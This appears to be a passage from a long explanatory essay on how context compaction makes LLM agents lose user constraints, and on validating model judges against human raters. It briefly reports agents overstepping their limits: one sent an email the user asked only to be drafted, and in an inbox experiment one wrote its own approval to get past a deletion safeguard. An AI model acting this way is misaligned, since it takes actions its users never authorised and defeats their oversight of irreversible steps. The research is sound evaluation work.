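The low scores therefore reflect both the constraints the compactor dropped and a model's tendency to neglect a constraint it read 100,000 tokens ago. For two other models, having the constraint somewhere in the full history barely helped, raising Qwen3-30B's compliance from 44.5% to 45.7% and Gemma-4-E4B's from 37.9% to 39.3%. Both complied more often when working from summaries, even though the compactor had retained only 18.5% of the constraints.

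The baseline is also slightly inaccurate. LLMLingua-2 retained none of the constraints in the tool-use setting but still had an effective retention of 0.075, while Qwen3 retained 2.1% and reached 0.14. Shortening the history apparently changes a model's choices whether or not the constraint is kept. A summary made from a history without the constraint would be a better baseline, because it would differ from the upper bound only in the constraint.

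However, testing the model with a choice between two responses may understate the damage from compaction. For six of the constraints, the researchers also let the model write its own response or call a tool. It complied in 73.4% of cases with the full history, 31.8% after compaction and 27.8% when it had never received the constraint (these rates exclude responses the judge couldn't classify). Compaction therefore removed nearly all of the constraint's effect. For example, when asked to tell Sarah that the user would be late, the model sent the email instead of drafting it. This test is closer to real use, so its result probably deserves more weight.

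### Constraints that people wrote themselves

The fifteen constraints are artificial, and a compactor could reasonably treat a stray sentence about metric units as noise. Wang and colleagues therefore collected 126 constraints from GitHub issues and recordings of coding agents working on those issues. For example, one issue included an instruction to ignore certain runtime errors about tracing.

Retention was again poor, at 28.6% for the best compactor, and on these tasks it barely predicted whether the agent would comply. Compliance was between 80.2% and 85.7% for all the compactors, compared with 93% to 98% when the constraint came after the summary. LLMLingua-2 retained one of the 126 constraints, and the agent complied with 80.2% of them. The best compactor retained 36, and the agent complied with 83.3%, which is four more constraints than with LLMLingua-2.

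Perhaps many of the constraints require what a competent programmer would do anyway. The earlier work may also reveal the constraints, since the agent could see the issue throughout and sometimes repeated the constraint as it worked. The researchers could not separate these explanations or calculate effective retention here, because there is no recording of the same agent working without the constraint.

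A lost constraint does most harm when it asks for something that the agent would not otherwise do, as Maya's does.

### Keeping the rules out of the summary

Rules can easily be lost in a summary or neglected in a long history, so a developer can store them elsewhere. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and decide whether it contained an instruction meant to last. The software kept these instructions in a separate list and added it after every summary.

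The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, close to the upper bound. Asking the compactor to preserve constraints was much less effective. In the chat setting, adding a sentence to the prompt raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

Some of the improvement in compliance must come from the list's position at the end of the context, where models follow rules best. This placement is an advantage of the method, but it means that retention alone does not explain the gain. The test also made extraction fairly easy, because each constraint began with "For the rest of this session". A list like this must also drop rules that no longer apply. For example, once Maya has confirmed the deletions, "delete nothing until I confirm" should no longer restrict the agent.

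### When the agent acts on the wrong entry

An agent can also fail by following its summary exactly. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* examined 29 compaction prompts and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps as well as facts. After compaction, the agent can't tell which parts of the summary came from tool results and which parts the compactor made up.

The researchers traced 35 failed runs on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, three contradicted a tool output, and four were supported. In one task, the user wanted the agent to text a friend some movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this was shortened to sending her the movie list, so the agent sent every title, including those she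 hadn't asked for. A judge using a rubric that rewards specific, executable next steps could easily give that entry a good mark.

The paper's proposed remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, deletes such entries. Software splits the summary into entries and finds related passages in the tool outputs. A model called Jev then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from a tool output or the previous summary. The software removes every entry with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

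Jev is good at this task, with the AUROC of 0.905 mentioned earlier. But in a sample of 298 decisions and to-dos, having a source did not predict whether an entry was correct. Entries with a source were correct 92.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for those without one. Jev's source score separated correct from incorrect entries with an AUROC of 0.444, which is no better than guessing given that only 24 entries were incorrect.

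Pruning helped all the same. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three of its runs, with Jev as the judge and with the agent's own model in that role:

| Benchmark and agent | Ordinary summary | Pruned by Jev | Pruned by the agent's model | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 78.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% | 73.8% |
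| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73.7% | 60.0% | 75.8% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 76.8% | 70.5% | 72.6% |

The gains with Jev are 15 and 12 tasks out of 168 on AppWorld, and 5 and 2 out of 95 on OfficeBench. The OfficeBench gains could easily be due to chance, but results improved with Jev in all four comparisons.

### How pruning can work without finding the errors

Entries without a source can be as accurate as the others even if failures follow them and deleting them helps.

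The failure analysis started from failed runs. Agents act on plans, which usually have no source. Jev found none for 67.7% of open to-dos and 86.1% of pending requests, compared with 3.4% of exact identifiers. An agent that picked a to-do at random would therefore usually act on an entry without a source, whether or not the run succeeded, so the share found in the failed runs, 22 out of 29 (76%), is about what one would expect. Successful runs presumably follow many such entries too, but the researchers did not count them.

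Pruning can still pay because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let h be the harm that a wrong entry does and v the value of a correct one. If 9.4% of the entries without a source are wrong, deleting them all helps when

0.094 × h > 0.906 × v, or v < 0.10 × h.

The benefit of a correct entry must therefore be less than about a tenth of the harm from a wrong one. This is plausible for a to-do on these benchmarks, because the user's instruction stays in the context and the agent can work out the next step again. It is much less plausible for an identifier or a search result, which the agent would have to look up again. So the source check works by finding entries the agent can do without, whether or not they are false.

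In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The compactor recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the meditation line instead of changing it to "no". When the compactor's entry was removed, the agent reread the instruction and succeeded in all three runs. But it also succeeded in one of the three runs with the faulty entry, so even a plainly wrong entry doesn't determine what the agent will do.

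The explanation probably doesn't account for the whole gain. In ten AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded every time with pruning and failed at least twice without it, but the researchers could trace the failures to an entry without a source in only four of these tasks. They also didn't test a version that simply drops the to-do and pending-request sections, which contained 59.5% of the entries that Jev removed. The choice of entries matters, though, because the agent's own model pruned about as many as Jev and made three of the four results worse.

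This method could be dangerous for Maya as it stands. If she had given her rule in the middle of the session, no tool output would support it, and the software might delete it. The researchers note that in longer conversations, earlier user messages would also have to count as a source, which they did not test. It seems sensible to combine the two remedies by keeping what the user said in a separate list and pruning the plans the compactor generated.

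### The questions that come later

A compactor has access to the agent's current task but must predict what the agent will need later. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much keeping the sentences needed for one question helps with later questions. They used 300 short texts from MultiRC, a reading test with several questions per text. GPT-6 Luna was shown the first question and judged which sentences were needed to answer it. The researchers used these judgments to choose a quarter of the text to keep, then asked all the questions. For comparison, they also deleted sentences at random.

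With the same number of tokens left, the selected text beat the random text by 11.4 points on the current question. On later questions the difference was −0.4 points (95% interval −1.5 to 0.6), which averages two opposite effects. About a third of the later questions relied on some of the same sentences as the current one, and on these accuracy was 4.3 points higher with the selected text. On the others it was 2.9 points lower, because the selected text contained less of their evidence than a random quarter would have.

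In one text, the current question was whether Pushkin had published and won recognition. Selection kept the two sentences about that but deleted the one about his transfer from the capital in 1820, the subject of a later question. Random deletion happened to keep that sentence.

Written summaries also worked well for the current question but poorly for later ones. When two models summarized each text for the current question, accuracy on that question was 88.5% and 89.2%, about the same as with the full text. On later questions, accuracy with one set of summaries was 2.9 points lower than with random deletion, and the other set was not detectably better than random deletion. Summaries that the same models wrote for unknown future questions beat random deletion by 7.6 and 10.9 points. A judge that tested the summaries only on the current question would have given the highest scores to the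 ones that did worst on later questions.

Yao and colleagues found a different result with agents' histories. They used recordings of an agent that served retail customers, and asked which order number, product number or other identifier the agent would need. Selecting text for the next tool call beat random deletion by 22.3 points on later calls. A customer who asks about an order usually keeps talking about the same order, so what the agent needs now and what it needs later overlap far more than in a reading test. But the questions were only about identifiers, so we can infer little from the overlap about Maya's rule, which matters only when the agent is about to delete something.

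On a smaller sample, a method designed to anticipate later calls did 12.8 points better on those calls but 10.6 points worse on the next one.

Yao and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Luna whether each shortened text contained what a later question required. Even when given the question, Luna was better at identifying missing evidence (AUROC 0.83) than at identifying answers that had changed from right to wrong (0.71). When some of the evidence was gone, the model still correctly answered 71% of the questions it had got right with the full text, partly because every answer was a yes or no.

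### Why the summary has to come before the question

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the situation as a problem about communication. Alice has the history and may send Bob one message of at most B bits. Bob has a question that Alice hasn't seen, and must answer it from her message. Alice is the compactor, her message is the compacted context, and Bob is the model that continues the work. The researchers prove that the two problems are equivalent:

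smallest budget B that answers the questions with error at most ε = one-way communication complexity of the same questions at error ε.

The proof is short. The compactor and the model that reads its output are the same pair of functions as Alice's and Bob's strategies, so they make the same errors. The result is useful because mathematicians have already worked out the right-hand side for many kinds of question.

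Some kinds of information have no good summary. Suppose an agent has recorded the N packages that a program depends on, out of U possible ones, and the user may later ask whether any of them appear on a list of packages with security holes. The user could name any package, so the summary must preserve the whole set exactly, which takes at least N × log₂(U/N) bits. With 1,000 packages out of about a million, this is roughly 10,000 bits. A plain list of 20-bit codes takes 20,000 bits, so no compactor can save more than about half.

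Real compactors can also fall far short of what is possible. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that after compaction it would only have to say whether a given address had been on the list. Anthropic's compaction service reduced the list to a general description, such as many fake PayPal pages and a lot of Canadian hockey. From these summaries, the model answered 50.5% to 55.5% of questions wrong, no better than guessing. With the full list, it got 2% wrong. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size as the summaries. This is an extreme task for a written summary, but someone reading the description would probably have found it sensible.

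The theorem is about what the message contains, so it doesn't establish whether a real model will use that content correctly. It also assumes that Bob has no other information. An agent that can reread its files may need much less in the message.

### What a judge can score at the moment of compaction

A judge that grades a summary as soon as the compactor writes it is in Alice's position. It can see the whole history but not the question. Its score therefore depends on a guess about what the agent will need, even if every individual judgment is right. Suppose Maya's summary covers everything about the newsletters and nothing about her landlord. A judge that expects 5% of the remaining work to involve the landlord would score the summary at 95%. If the landlord's lawyer then writes and half of the work involves the landlord, the same summary should score 50%.

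In one research task in *CompAct-Bench*, the agent had to identify a mathematician from clues about three co-authors. By the time its context was compacted, it had a strong candidate and only needed to confirm some details. It finished correctly in two rounds from one model's summary and in five from another's. The summary was easy to get right because there was little to remember and nothing unresolved that a compactor could have described wrongly.

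For longer or more open work, a developer can make the guess about later questions explicit by listing the ones the score covers. Some items, such as a user's standing instructions, always belong on that list. Chen and colleagues' system avoids part of the guess because its judge also receives the agent's next few steps.

### A tutor that forgot its students

Waiting until the agent has answered doesn't help if the judge sees only the answer. In *Context Engineering in 2026*, Bouchard describes tests of an AI tutor at Towards AI, which sells courses for engineers. At the start of a session, a simulated student mentioned a fact, such as being weak at a certain topic. About ten turns later, the student asked something that depended on that fact, such as which topic to practice that evening. A session counted only if compaction occurred between the two.

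In the main comparison, the tutor's usual setup, which cleared old tool outputs and summarized old turns, passed 58% of these probes, while a setup that kept the full history passed all of them. A judge that wasn't told which setup it was grading rated 97% to 99% of the usual setup's answers as good, and it approved every answer in which the tutor had lost the fact. The usual setup passed only 38% of probes in a smaller follow-up, but the approval rate comes from the main comparison and should be compared with the 58%.

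The judge approved these answers because it was given the question, the answer and the grading criterion, but apparently not the start of the conversation, so it couldn't detect that good advice was about the wrong topic. The result doesn't show that a judge with the full history would make the same mistake, and it comes from one product, with a single trial per setup in the main comparison. But many teams grade their agents' replies one at a time, and that kind of test can't detect forgetting.

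Bouchard's probes did detect it, because the grader knew which fact the answer had to use. They also required the tutor to apply the fact, not just repeat it. An equivalent test for Maya's agent would be to plant her rule in a copy of the inbox, let compaction run, tell the agent to continue, and count the deletions.

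## How much human rating is still needed, and for what

Model judges produced almost all the figures on what compaction loses, so those figures are only as good as the judges. The main compaction studies checked their judges as follows:

| Study | What the judge decided | Who checked it, on how much | Blinding | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Scores of 0 to 5 for answers to probes | No check reported; cites results for GPT-4 | Judge did not know the compaction method | None reported |
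| Li and colleagues | Scores of 0 to 5 for summaries | No human check reported; the same judge scored 79 samples three times | Not described | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a compacted context contains a constraint | One person, 50 contexts | Person did not see the verdicts | 50 of 50 |
| Wang and colleagues, second check | The same | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 1,985 contexts | Separate verdicts | 98.5%, kappa 0.93 |
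| *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ProgramBench | Which of three rules a summary states | One author, 110 summaries | Author did not see the verdicts | Kappa 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the rule |
| *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, real users | Whether a summary keeps a user's constraint | GPT-5.6 Sol, 269 constraints | Separate verdicts | 88.8%, kappa 0.68 |
| *Prune the Summary, Not the History* | Whether an entry has a source | Models in two rounds, 300 entries; the authors settled ten disagreements | Annotators saw neither the judge's scores nor the run's outcome | Kappa 0.95 between rounds; AUROC 0.905 for the judge |
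| *CompAct-Bench* | What each summary lost or distorted | The authors, "a subset" | Judge did not know the compactor | None reported |

Human raters have mostly checked the judge on its easiest task, closed checks for a named constraint or rule. Across all six studies, two people labeled 160 compacted contexts without seeing the judge's verdicts. By comparison, *CompAct-Bench* required about 67,000 verdicts (200 tasks with 28 items each, every item checked in twelve summaries). Its researchers reviewed labels the model had already assigned, which is a weaker test than labeling from scratch.

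### What 50 out of 50 proves

If a judge agrees with a person on a share p of all items, the chance of 50 matches in a row is p⁵⁰. This chance falls to 2.5% when

p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.93,

so 93% is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. A judge that is wrong about one item in 14 could still get a perfect score on a sample of 50. Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

| Items checked, all in agreement | Lower limit for the true agreement |
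|---|---|
| 25 | 86% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 200 | 98% |
| 370 | 99% |

Wang and colleagues picked 25 contexts that GPT-5.4 had marked as containing the constraint and 25 that it had marked as lacking the constraint, so the lower limit on its accuracy for each verdict separately is only 86%. The compactors retained 17% of constraints on average, but if 14% of the "lost" verdicts were wrong, the true figure would be about 28%. Such a large error is unlikely because the second judge disagreed with GPT-5.4 on only about 30 of 1,985 contexts, although both models could make the same mistake.

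The result also holds only for similar items. All 50 contexts came from tests with the fifteen constraints that the researchers wrote. If they drew the "lost" cases at random, about a third came from the two compactors that keep almost nothing, and those cases are easy to judge. Judges agreed less on constraints from real users, with a kappa of 0.68 instead of 0.93. The users' wording may not be the only reason, since the judges and prompts also differed. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that 50 out of 50 on invented constraints carries over to real ones.

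A human check that finds disagreements with a model judge can be more useful than one that finds none, because the disagreements can show which way the judge errs. For *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, one author chose and labeled 110 summaries that covered each model, early and late compactions, and different numbers of missing rules. Each summary was checked for three rules, and the author disagreed with the judge on 21 of the 330 verdicts. In 16 of these, the judge marked a rule as kept and the author marked it as dropped. The judge was therefore slightly lenient, and using the author's labels would add about 0.1 missing rules per summary. Agreement was highest for the ban on internet access (kappa 0.96) and lowest for the vaguer requirement to write the program from scratch (0.80). Only one person did the labeling, and a second might have interpreted that requirement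 differently.

### Correcting a judge's rate

A judge doesn't have to be accurate for its results to be useful, provided that its error rates are known. The summaries it flags are a mixture of real detections and false alarms:

flagged = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

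Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Suppose a judge flags 8% of summaries and has the error rates of Fox and colleagues' pipeline for clinical notes, which flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean ones. Then

(8 − 2.7) / (24.6 − 2.7) = 5.3 / 21.9 ≈ 0.24.

About 24% of the summaries would have an omission, three times the share that the judge flagged.

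Dividing by 0.219 also multiplies any error in the numerator by about 4.6. The false-alarm rate of 2.7% comes from three of 112 notes, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 7.6%. Across that range, the formula's result falls from 31% to 2%. A developer would need to measure false alarms on many more clean summaries before relying on the 24%.

The estimate becomes useless as the two rates converge. One of Fox and colleagues' simpler judges flagged 9.6% of notes with an omission and 8.9% of notes without one. If it flagged 9.0% of a new set, the estimated share of notes with an omission would be 14%, but if it flagged 9.5%, the estimate would be 86%. When the two rates are equal, the flags contain no information about omissions and the formula divides by zero.

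The rates also have to come from the same kind of data they are applied to. On notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline's false-alarm rate rose to 22%. If a developer applied the old rates to a set of these notes that were all sound, the formula would put the share of flawed notes at 88%.

### A published rate that needs correcting

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* gives enough detail about its labeled sample to correct one of its own figures, the share of summary entries without a source. The sample contains 300 decisions and to-dos from summaries. The judge, Jev, found no source for 137 of them, or 46%. The annotators found no source for 54, so the correct share is 18%. These counts are inferred from the paper's published percentages, which fit no other counts. The paper describes Jev's figures as upper bounds but doesn't say how far off they are.

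From the same counts, Jev flagged 49 of the 54 entries without a source (91%) and 88 of the 246 with one (36%). These rates can't be applied to each type of entry separately. Across all summaries, Jev flagged 21.0% of decisions, and for those the formula gives

(21.0 − 35.8) / (90.7 − 35.8) ≈ −0.27,

which is impossible. Jev must raise far fewer false alarms on decisions than on to-dos, so each type needs its own labeled sample.

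The corrected share also makes the paper's claim that unsupported entries cause failures more plausible. In its failure analysis, 22 of the 29 entries (76%) that agents followed in failed runs had no support. That rate is unremarkable for plans by Jev's count, but it is far above the corrected 18%. The comparison is rough, because the failure analysis counted only tool outputs as support, while the sample of 300 also counted the previous summary.

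Models assigned all but ten of these 600 labels. The two rounds of annotation agreed on 98.7% of the source labels and 98.0% of the correctness labels, and the researchers settled the ten disagreements. A kappa of 0.95 between rounds means that the labels are repeatable, but both rounds may have misread the same entries. The researchers could have tested for this by checking 50 of the agreed labels themselves.

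### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

A developer can avoid borrowing error rates by labeling a random sample of their own summaries. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) is a method for combining such a sample with a model's predictions for everything else. For a simple rate, it amounts to

estimate = judge's rate on all summaries + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labeled sample.

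Suppose a judge flags 8% of 2,000 summaries. A person labels a random sample of 100 and finds 24 flawed, while the judge flagged 8 of the same 100. The estimated share of flawed summaries is then 8% + (24% − 8%) = 24%. The human labels correct the judge's average error, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor.

The judge makes the estimate more precise, by an amount that depends on its accuracy. If six of its eight flags are right and it misses the other 18 flawed summaries, the margin of error is 8.3 points, compared with 8.4 from the 100 human labels alone, so its 2,000 verdicts add almost nothing. If the judge instead disagrees with the person on only three of the 100 summaries, the margin shrinks to 3.9 points, which would take about 470 human labels to match.

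The method therefore saves the most work on closed checks, where judges are already good, and little on open checks for omissions, where help is needed most. It corrects only the overall rate and doesn't show which of the 1,900 unlabeled summaries are flawed.

### Can the judge replace a rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. At least three people label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model's label or that person's is closer to the others' labels. Because human labels cost more, the model gets an allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. The model passes if, with this allowance, it beats at least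 half of the people by a statistically significant margin.

Suppose three colleagues label 100 summaries, and the test leaves out one of them, Ann, to compare her with the judge. Ann matches the other two at least as well as the judge does on 95 summaries, and the judge matches them at least as well as Ann does on 90. The judge's score of 0.90 is 0.05 below Ann's 0.95, which is well within the allowance for experts, so the judge counts as beating Ann under the test.

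None of the compaction studies could run this test, because none reports having three people label the same summaries. It would be worth running on a rubric like Factory's, where scoring takes judgment and nobody knows how well people would agree. But passing would only mean that the judge is about as good as one member of that panel, and SummEval's two panels showed that ratings can depend heavily on who the members are. The test is also a poor fit for questions on which one person has the final say, such as what Maya meant by an instruction.

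### When two ratings are both defensible

Raters can disagree without either being mistaken. Suppose Maya wrote "delete nothing until I confirm" and the summary contains "deletions are pending Maya's review". One rater might say the instruction survived, because a review implies approval. Another might say it was lost, because nothing in the summary forbids deleting. If each must choose one label, one of them will mark the judge wrong whatever it answers.

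When people and models have to choose one answer to an ambiguous rating question, they may resolve the ambiguity differently, which distorts their measured agreement. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable and comparing the judge's answers with those sets. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine models, the judge selected using forced choices sometimes performed about 30% worse than the judge selected using the sets.

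A stricter criterion can remove some of the ambiguity. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the judge for ProgramBench must mark a rule as dropped unless the summary states it explicitly. For real users' sessions, the judge also accepts a constraint that the summary "clearly implies". The looser wording is reasonable because an agent could still follow an implied rule, but it leaves more room for disagreement. Developers comparing retention rates from different studies should check which standard each judge applied.

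### Where a model's closed check is enough

A model judge can check summaries without human raters if each question is about one named item, the criterion is strict, and someone has validated the judge on similar items. Much of the routine work meets these conditions, such as testing whether summaries still contain a fixed list of instructions after each change to a compaction prompt.

A model judge can also compare prompts without a labeled sample when the difference is large. In Wang and colleagues' research setting, GPT-5.4-mini retained 98% of constraints with Pi's prompt and 26% with Anthropic's. Even if the judge were wrong about 14% of the constraints it marked as retained with Pi's prompt and 14% of those it marked as lost with Anthropic's, the rates would be about 84% and 36%. A difference of three or four percentage points would need a labeled sample.

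Software can search directly for text that should survive word for word. If the program copies Maya's instructions into the compacted context, a string comparison can confirm that they are there, and no judge is needed.

Validating a closed check also takes fairly little rater time. A 1,250-token summary takes about four minutes to read, so labeling 100 of them takes six or seven hours, only slightly longer than the five hours it takes to read a single 100,000-token history.

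### Where people are still needed

Someone has to decide which facts are important. Fox and colleagues found that models agreed little better than chance on which facts were critical until they were given written criteria. A person can write those criteria once, and models can then apply them to thousands of items. *CompAct-Bench* let a model list what the agent would need, and its overall loss rate counts a lost prohibition the same as a lost minor fact. Users or experienced colleagues could grade a few of these lists to find out whether the lost items include important ones.

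The answer key also needs an audit, which should cover what was left out as well as what was included. To collect natural constraints, Wang and colleagues searched GitHub issues for phrases such as "do not" and found 1,610 candidate paragraphs. Two model passes labeled each paragraph, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then checked the constraints the models had extracted and ended up with 126. This check can catch constraints that were wrongly included, but not ones the models rejected. To look for those, a person could read 50 of the nearly 1,500 other paragraphs. Even if none contained a constraint, up to 7% of the rest still might, which is about 100 paragraphs. Missing constraints would bias the retention rate only if summaries lose them more or less often than the ones the models found.

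An error in an answer key affects every compactor tested with it, so human raters' time is usually better spent checking the key than checking individual verdicts. In *CompAct-Bench*, all twelve compactors share one answer key per task. The coding histories used to write the keys average 2,300 tokens at the early cut and 5,500 at the late one, so a person could read one in 7 to 17 minutes. Raters would have to sample a smaller share of the research and office histories, which are longer.

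When two judges disagree, a person can read just the disputed items. The two judges of the 269 constraints from real users put the loss at 19% and 24.5%. They agreed that 43 constraints were dropped and 196 were kept, and disagreed on the other 30. If they were right whenever they agreed, the true share dropped is between 16% (43 of 269) and 27% (73 of 269), and a person could find it by reading the 30 disputed items in an afternoon. To test that assumption, the person should also read some of the agreed items, without knowing which items the judges disagreed on.

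The developer needs a new sample of human-rated summaries when the compactor, the prompt or the kind of task changes. A judge validated on explicit rules in coding sessions, for example, may do worse on a request that a user makes in passing. The developer should draw the sample at random from the new summaries, because picking only suspicious ones would overstate the error rate.

Judges need the most human checking where losing information would do the most harm. For Maya's instruction, the dangerous mistake is a verdict of "kept" when the instruction is gone. Wang and colleagues' annotator checked 25 "kept" verdicts, so the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 370 error-free "kept" verdicts. Even then, the judge could still miss a lost instruction in an individual user's summary.

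Having Maya approve a deletion is safer than having anyone rate the summary. The software can block the deletion tool until she clicks a button, which works whatever the summary contains. The approval has to come from outside the conversation, because in the inbox experiment the agent sometimes wrote its own approval.

### The case against human labels

Feng and colleagues argue that human labels are too unreliable to be the standard. They point out that annotators agreed with each other 66% of the time in one dataset and 63% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' study of chatbot answers. They also argue that people miss subtle errors in long answers and prefer answers that match their own false beliefs. Rating is also slow. Twenty graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers of clearly different quality and 10.4 minutes when the answers were similar.

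This is a good argument against using one person's overall preference as the truth, but it is weaker for closed checks. The 63% counts ties, and without them the figure was 81%. Both figures come from a question with no fixed criterion. On whether the ban on internet access was retained, the author's labels and the judge's verdicts had a kappa of 0.96, and agreement that close would not be possible if human labels of retention were mostly noise.

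Feng and colleagues propose consistency tests that need no human labels. But to show that consistent judges are also accurate, they rely partly on LLMBar, a benchmark whose correct answers come from human annotators.

Their objection does apply to how most compaction studies have used human labels. With only one rater, nobody can tell whether the judge or the rater is wrong when they disagree. A second person could have labeled Wang and colleagues' 50 contexts in a few hours.
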